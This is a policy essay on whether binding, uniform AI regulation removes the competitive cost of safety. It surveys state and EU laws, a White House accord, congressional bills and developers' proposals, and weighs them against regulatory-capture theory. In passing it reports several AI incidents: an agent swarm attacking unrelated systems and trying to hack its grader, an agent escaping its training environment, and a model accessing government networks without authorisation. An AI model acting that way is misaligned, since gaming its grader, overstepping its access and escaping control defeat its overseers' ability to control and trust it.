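# Uniform binding regulation as a way to remove the competitive cost of AI safety

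## The claim and the law as it stands

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest available capability. They spend money and time on safety by testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding the trained parameters against theft, and sometimes holding back a release. Some of them say that a company that does this can lose business to rivals that don't, and that governments should therefore adopt uniform binding regulation. This means legal duties that apply to every competitor above a stated threshold and are enforced by penalties or the power to block a product.

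The argument is that safety measures take money or time or reduce capability, so a company that adopts them alone loses ground to its competitors. A rule that binds them all removes that disadvantage. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, made a narrow version of this argument when it endorsed a California bill on AI transparency. It wrote that labs could otherwise face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the bill would create a "level playing field" on disclosure. But publishing documents takes little money or time, and the argument matters most for precautions that take months or reduce capabilities. As of early December 2026, American laws mostly require only documents and audits.

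### Why a promise is not enough

The second step makes this a collective action problem: a situation in which each party does better by refusing to do something, although all would be better off if all did it. Suppose two identical developers are deciding whether to run a long safety test before a release. Running the test costs 3 units. It also lowers the chance of an accident that would turn customers and governments against the whole industry, which is worth 2 units to each developer, whoever ran the test. And if only one of them runs it, 4 units of business pass to the other, which ships first. One developer's result then looks like this:

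| | Rival tests | Rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | +1 | −5 |
| Developer does not test | +6 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is 5 units better off skipping the test than running it. The rival has the same incentive, so both skip the test and get 0, although each would get 1 if both ran it. A mutual promise to test does not change the incentive, because either side still gains 5 by breaking it. A penalty removes the incentive if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 5.

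In this example, the competitive cost of safety is the 4 units of market position a firm loses by taking a precaution its rivals do not take. The absolute cost is the 3 units that the precaution itself costs. A common rule removes the competitive cost but not the absolute cost. If every developer has to run a six-week test, none overtakes another during those six weeks, but all of them still pay their testers and collect their revenue six weeks late. If each test were worth only 1 unit to each developer instead of 2, both developers would be worse off under the rule (1 + 1 − 3 = −1), and the case for it would have to rest on the benefit to the public.

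### What "uniform" and "binding" mean

No AI law applies to everyone. Legislatures set a threshold, usually based on the computation used to train a model and sometimes also on revenue, and the rule applies uniformly above it. The choice of threshold determines which developers can still undercut competitors that must comply. Anthropic endorsed the California bill but warned that a threshold based on computation might miss some powerful models.

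A rule can be "binding" because breaking it brings a fine or because a regulator can block the product. A company can decide to pay the fine if it expects to earn more by breaking the rule, but blocking the product removes those earnings.

The duties also vary in how demanding they are. The lightest is disclosure, as in California's law, where the developer has to publish what it does about safety but largely decides for itself what to do. Mandatory testing is more demanding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally.

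Certification is a regulator's finding that a particular product design meets stated standards. It has hardly been used for frontier models. The nearest AI example is in the EU's AI Act, which in some cases requires a body designated by a national authority to assess and certify a biometric identification system before it goes on sale. The EU has since postponed its rules on such high-risk uses. Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator grants permission. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, another bill that Hashim and colleagues cover, would apply this to advanced models by barring their release without approval.

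These differences matter for the third step of the argument. A disclosure law equalises the burden of disclosing. If one developer tests for six weeks and another for six days, both comply by publishing how long they tested, but the slower one still loses about five weeks.

### Three state laws and the EU's AI Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first of the American laws. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update these definitions.

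Large developers carry most of the duties. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months.

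Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. But the act's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so these duties bind smaller ones rather weakly.

The penalty is small even for large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the threshold for the act's full duties. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the act does not let California stop a release.

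The larger limitation is that each company writes the framework it has to comply with. The statute lists topics that the framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations and the security of model parameters, but sets no minimum for any of them. A developer is liable for breaking its own framework but not for writing a lax one, and it can loosen a strict one if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a company under competitive pressure can still cut corners on safety, though the law makes it harder to do so secretly.

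New York and Illinois followed the same template. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the state later amended it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois statute, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking the definitions and thresholds of both the California act and the amended New York one. According to DLA Piper (2026), the three laws are very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois adds an audit.

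From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. An audit narrows the gap between what a developer promises in its framework and what it does, but it cannot fix a weak framework. Illinois also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), while California allows 15 days. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

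The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires more. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California figure. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The European Commission can fine a provider. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which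 no American state can do under the three laws above.

| Law | Threshold for the main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty | In effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 | Governor's office; amended act |
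| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027; audits January 2028 | Latham & Watkins; Illinois Senate Republicans |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations (presumption of systemic risk) | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |

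Of the duties in the table, only the Californian and European ones were in effect in early December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three state laws "essentially a national framework". That seems fair for disclosure, or will be from January. Congress could override this framework, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

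### The White House accord

The main federal instrument was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch but is not listed as a signatory.

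The accord has four layers. First, a company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them again. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems reported.

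The list is reasonable, and in places more demanding than SB 53, which doesn't require an external auditor. But Mascellino reports that the agreement created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already doing some of these things in some form, or had previously committed to them. According to the agreement's text, it may "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law. Amodei told reporters the agreement was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

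The accord corresponds to the mutual promise in the two-developer example above. A signatory that quietly skimps on its controls keeps any business it wins by doing so, and the only penalty is damage to its reputation if the auditor's findings become public.

The accord has at least moved quickly. On 3 December, the heads of the administration's AI task force and the company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, a year before the Illinois audit requirement takes effect. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

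Federal oversight goes beyond the voluntary accord. The government had already intervened in particular model releases in June 2026. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) also reports that on 9 October the administration made incident reporting mandatory for all AI companies, after an Anthropic model had accessed government networks without authorisation. AiSeek is a weak source for so large a change, and even by its account the administration had not specified any penalties.

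### Congress

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a binding alternative. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable technical standards and security controls. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat.

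Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate never voted on the bill, so its failure is little evidence of how many senators would have supported it. Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that a federal standard must also deal with the patchwork of state laws, but he did not reject legislation outright. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, made something close to the competitive argument on the floor when he asked whether companies heading for the largest stock-market listings in history would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense.

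Cruz had been negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that same morning that the talks had stalled and that any committee action would wait until the "lame duck" session after the November election. The prospects had looked better two weeks earlier, when Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

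By 4 December Congress had still passed no frontier safety law, but Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals before it: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER is the least strict, with no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

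Any of the three would come much closer than SB 53 to the kind of rule the competitive argument depends on, because the government could keep a non-compliant product off the market. SAFE was the only one with support from both parties, though its only Republican supporter was Celeste Maloy of Utah, and it was still a discussion draft. Under it, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

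## The developers' case for rules that bind every competitor

Manufacturers made this argument long before AI companies existed. In 1863, 26 firms with potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law on child labour in their own trade. They wrote that they deplored its evils but could not prevent them "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". Karl Marx, who quotes the petition in a footnote to chapter 10 of the first volume of *Capital*, thought an individual employer's good or ill will made little difference here. If the pottery next door works its children longer hours, a kinder owner has higher costs and sells less. In 1864 Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts, which limited children's hours.

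The firms admitted that their use of child labor was harmful and asked for a law against it. An inspector could check whether they complied, because a child working late in the evening is hard to hide. Compliance is harder to check in AI, since an outsider can't tell whether a company tested a model properly without access to the company. Most of the developers' proposals therefore include some way to give outsiders that access.

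### Licensing, then disclosure

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability, and should be able to take the licence away. Amodei testified to the same subcommittee in July. He compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, and said that new ones should have to pass safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before release. Both men argued mainly that AI is dangerous. That argument doesn't depend on careful firms losing business, because a product that could kill many people is a reason for regulation even if only one company makes it.

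Anthropic raised the issue of competition when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, speaking of a "level playing field" on disclosure. It also wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. So the company was asking for a guard against backsliding, not for help with a precaution that competition kept it from taking alone. It liked the bill partly because the bill omitted the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a year earlier.

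### Why Amodei asked for a power to block releases

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft designs.

Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computation. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable danger, the government could block the model's release. The testers could work for a federal agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models' parameters against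 theft and report serious incidents promptly. Amodei wanted the blocking power limited to the four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

Amodei gives two explanations of why Anthropic had settled for disclosure until then. The first is that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Disclosure would produce the evidence for a better-aimed law. The second is that most policymakers and companies saw AI as something like the latest consumer app, and weak measures "felt like all that was possible". The explanations don't quite match, because the first implies that strict rules would have been a mistake in 2024, while the second implies that they would have been welcome but politically unachievable. Amodei's 2023 testimony, which called for tests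 before release, fits the second better.

Amodei attributed the change to new evidence. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models could endanger the financial system and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He expected that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after. He also acknowledged that the aeroplane comparison could become outdated, and that the rules might have to be harsher if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear material that could be turned into a weapon.

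In June, Amodei argued that a regulator should check AI models, as one already checks aeroplanes, because they can kill people. This reasoning does not depend on what rivals do.

### Three designs for a regulator

Within about five weeks that summer, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for governing frontier AI. All three wanted outsiders to test models before release and the United States to lead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the plans by the existing bodies they draw on. Hassabis's plan draws on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members, US securities brokers, under government oversight. Altman's draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons.

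| | Amodei's FAA model | Hassabis's FINRA model | Altman's IAEA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The federal government, using third-party tests | A standards body that the industry funds and the federal government oversees | An international forum led by the United States |
| Who is bound | Developers of models above a computation threshold | Volunteers at first; later, possibly, every developer that wants access to the market | Countries and companies that seek certification |
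| What happens on failure | The government blocks the release | Nothing compulsory at first; later, possibly, exclusion from the market | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |

The FAA model is the most useful of the three for a developer worried about being undercut, at least by domestic competitors. The power to block releases exists from the first day and covers every developer above the threshold. Under Hassabis's plan, a company could skip the voluntary reviews and ship first, so a careful firm would remain at a competitive disadvantage until the rules became binding, which might never happen.

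Altman's plan reaches further than either, because it would give foreign developers and their governments a reason to comply, namely access to American models and markets. But a country that can train its own frontier models and sell them at home has less to lose by staying out.

Hassabis's plan got the warmest reception. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk "a good starting point" and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, "excellent". It would be unwise to read much into their praise, because the plan begins with voluntary reviews and so requires little of them.

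### The call to slow down together

These designs mostly concern whether a given model is safe enough to release. By July, many of the people who build the models wanted the whole field to be able to slow down. That month, staff of frontier developers published a letter saying that competitive pressure stops any one company from slowing down by itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, puts their number at 1,134. Their view deserves some weight because they see the trade-offs up close and don't speak for their companies, although many of them presumably own shares in those companies.

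AI companies could try to agree among themselves. In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and would seek coordination with other labs. But an industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges, according to the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they sell, and a pact to build weaker models, or to build them later, could be seen as one.

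The Staffordshire potters thought a private agreement would not hold. AI developers share that worry, but they may also be forbidden to make such an agreement, a problem the potters didn't mention. A statute would deal with both problems.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, built his September plan around this limit on what companies can do alone. By "pacing" he meant deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting training altogether. Two developments persuaded him that pacing was necessary. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, which made progress much faster. And in what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared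 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
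3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

Anthropic committed at once to the first step, letting evaluators in, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. It did not commit to the second step, slowing down, on its own. Amodei wrote that slowing down required the whole industry, and that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. This difference fits the competitive argument, because a company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy and staff time, while one that slows down gives up part of its lead. Amodei argued that if all developers slowed down together, they would gain time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

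Three days earlier, OpenAI had also appealed for legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, called on Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026). He wanted common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules for reporting incidents, and shared measures of how far AI had come in improving itself. The requirements would apply to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups. Until Congress acted, he wanted states to converge on similar laws that it could later adopt, an approach he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI endorsed four more California bills that day, some of which it had previously declined to back. One would designate qualified independent assessors and another would regulate AI auditors.

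Lehane hardly mentions the danger of falling behind domestic rivals. He argues from the speed of AI progress and from public trust, and calls strong safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". The trust he has in mind belongs largely to the whole industry, like the shared benefit in the two-developer example above, though he leaves out the lost business. If safeguards instead won customers for the company that adopted them, it should want them whatever its rivals did, which would weaken the competitive argument for regulation.

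Later in September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a mechanism for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Altman also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the September plan into an outline for legislation. It has five principles, most of which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes at length:

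1. **Risk assessment.** A company must assess the risks, including those from poor alignment and weak security, each time it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It must also publicly disclose serious incidents attributed to the model.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties that they license, must test frontier models rigorously.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer must admit outside assessors, who judge whether its safety practices are adequate and check that they work as described.
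4. **A speed limit.** A company must wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government holds back models that reach certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match.

In June, Amodei had written about blocking the deployment of finished models. Now he wanted the government to be able to stop internal training and internal use too, under a defined administrative process. This closes an important gap, because a developer can gain on its rivals by using a model in its own research without selling it, and a rule that governs only releases would not remove this advantage.

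Dario Amodei, as quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants a federal law to be mainly a floor. States could go further in most areas, and compliance with the federal law would not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. The rules would therefore not be completely uniform, and developers would have several rulebooks to follow. The playing field could still be level, since a stricter state law would normally apply to all the large developers doing business in that state.

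The fourth principle, a compulsory pause between training a model and using it to help build its successor, is the most novel and relies most on the competitive argument. Because each generation of models helps to build the next, the pause slows the whole cycle. As Amodei describes it, the pause restricts the model's use in building its successor and does not by itself stop a company from selling the model. He compares the pause to a control rod, which engineers insert into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction.

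Anthropic has adopted the wait on its own as an experiment, but for only 14 days. It is asking for a common wait four to six times as long. A firm that believed the competitive argument would behave this way, though Anthropic may have other reasons.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model. It is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their rough agreement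 is not independent confirmation.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that waited 60 to 90 days while its rivals did not wait could lose its whole lead. A common rule would prevent that, though it might still not provide enough time. In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and Gould and Bostock point out that four months falls well short of that.

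### The OpenAI memo

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They acknowledge that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power, but they want AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold. Constantin reports that they favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure, and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

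OpenAI says that cautious labs need shared rules so that they do not fall behind, and cites its own experience as evidence. In September, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it, the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

But the memo leaves out what would make the rules binding. According to Constantin, it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The proposal therefore has the same weakness as the White House accord. Lehane had already asked for mandatory rules on OpenAI's behalf, so the company may well expect a law to fill the gap. Amodei concluded more bluntly: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

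### Where the case depends on competition

Developers bring up competitive cost mainly when they want to slow down. The staff letter, Amodei's September and November essays and the Altman–Brockman memo all concern delay or limits on capability, and they all describe competition as an obstacle to caution, though they also argue from danger. The 2023 testimony, Amodei's June case for an FAA-style regulator and Lehane's September appeal mostly concern testing and oversight, and they rely almost entirely on the argument from danger. The summer plans of Hassabis and Altman belong with these, since Axios describes them as responses to cyber and biological threats. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is the exception, because it used the competitive argument to support a disclosure requirement that was easy to meet.

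An argument for regulation based on danger still holds even if developers lose no business by being safe. The case for making every developer wait the same length of time would then be weaker, because a company that could wait 60 days without falling behind its competitors could do so voluntarily.

So far the evidence that a developer would lose ground by taking safety measures its rivals don't comes largely from the companies themselves. OpenAI describes a "real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead. He calls a recent delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, "very substantial" in so close a race. Lifland estimates that this delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest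 of the company's research went on, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both judgements can be right, since a product that arrives six weeks late may lose customers even if the underlying research has barely slowed. Still, Lifland's estimate is a reason not to judge how much ground a company loses by the length of a delay.

Amodei thinks competition can also encourage safety. Anthropic calls this the "race to the top", in which one firm's good safety practice leads others to match it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This seems plausible for a practice that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy, such as publishing a safety framework, but less so for a three-month wait, which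 rivals can use to pull ahead.

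## The opposing positions

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics think he wants too much regulation, some think he wants too little, and others would leave regulation to the courts or the industry itself.

### Fixed costs and queues

David Sacks, the best-known critic, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. His economic argument is that a company pays much the same for required testing, reporting and audits whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at $65 billion by August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay 0.03% of its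 revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay 20%.

Sacks applied this argument to a draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress in October. The draft counts a model as frontier if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure the EU uses. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, leading models now take about 10^27, a hundred times as much, so Sacks says the rules would reach developers of much less capable systems. In an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he thought that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

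The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece by the regulatory adviser Eric Miller, uses a ten-person start-up as its example of a firm that could not comply. A company with $50 million to spend on training would be a better example, because few ten-person start-ups can afford a training run that reaches a threshold of 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second needs about 7 million hours to perform that many, which comes to between $14 million and $21 million at $2 to $3 an hour. Better chips lower the price, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year unless someone raises it.

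Sacks also objects to the delay. In August he called the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He wrote that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though all of them must follow safety rules and the big chains probably find this easier. That is a fair answer to the argument about fixed costs but a weaker one to the argument about queues, because a restaurant doesn't need an inspector's approval for each new dish.

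### The case for open models

Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks' side considers it "too powerful to centralize". Advocates of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also worry about centralization. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, they argue that no single company can decide who uses an open model or for what, that businesses can avoid depending on one supplier, and that researchers can take the model apart and modify it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

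American companies build products on these models too. On a July podcast, Sacks cited the start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which both trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 further on their own data, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). A company can do this on its own computers without sending anything to China. Sacks said that treating such models as tainted by intellectual property theft would put a "dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI.

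A uniform rule could force open models out of the market. Amodei's main worry about these models is that the developer cannot revoke access or update the safeguards after release. If a law required every developer to be able to do both, closed developers could comply at some expense, but open developers could not comply at all. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. He has a commercial interest in how much room they leave, since his company sells access to a closed model.

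### Why a company might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler gave the general theory behind this suspicion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. The state can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. Each of the few protected companies gains a lot from such a rule, while each customer loses only a little, so the companies lobby hard and the customers barely notice. In AI, the companies most likely to lose from a badly drawn rule can't lobby against it because they may not exist yet.

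Stigler's theory works best when the firms in an industry want the same rules, and the frontier developers only partly agree. Axios reports that in July OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts bill that lacked several features of the version Anthropic had supported, including independent tests every six months and civil penalties.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company could profit from a rule that raises its own costs, and so have a reason to ask for one. Suppose a large company makes a product for $8 and sells it for $10. A new rule adds $1 to its cost per unit but $3 to the cost of its smaller rivals, which raise their prices or leave the market. If the market price rises to $12, the large company's margin grows from $2 to $3. It gains as long as the price rises by more than its cost per unit does and it doesn't lose too many sales.

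A developer can benefit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more, so its willingness to bear the cost is weak evidence that it is acting in the public interest. But if the law exempts small companies, only the large company's costs rise, and the rule helps its smaller rivals.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described the politics of regulation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds. Bootleggers supported the same bans because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. When the argument is applied to AI, safety campaigners are the Baptists and the large developers are the bootleggers, although Anthropic might be both.

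Yandle's story is about why bans on Sunday liquor sales pass, and it doesn't settle whether drinking on Sunday does any harm. Anthropic could profit from a testing law and still be right that its models are dangerous. Yandle's theory is more useful for judging a law's details, because campaigners and companies may want the same law but care about different clauses. A company that hopes for protection from competitors will pay close attention to thresholds and exemptions.

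The developers' reply concerns those same clauses. Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. According to Kahn, he explained that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only cutting-edge models. SB 53 fits this description, because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A similar revenue test, or a threshold of 10^26 or 10^27 operations, would address much of Sacks's complaint about the October draft. Either would do less for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because it would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor.

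Some critics who are suspicious of the incumbents would accept a federal law. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, a 2025 libertarian attack on Amodei, quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, who thought national transparency rules were "absolutely the way to go" but objected to fifty different state versions.

### Voluntary restraint and liability

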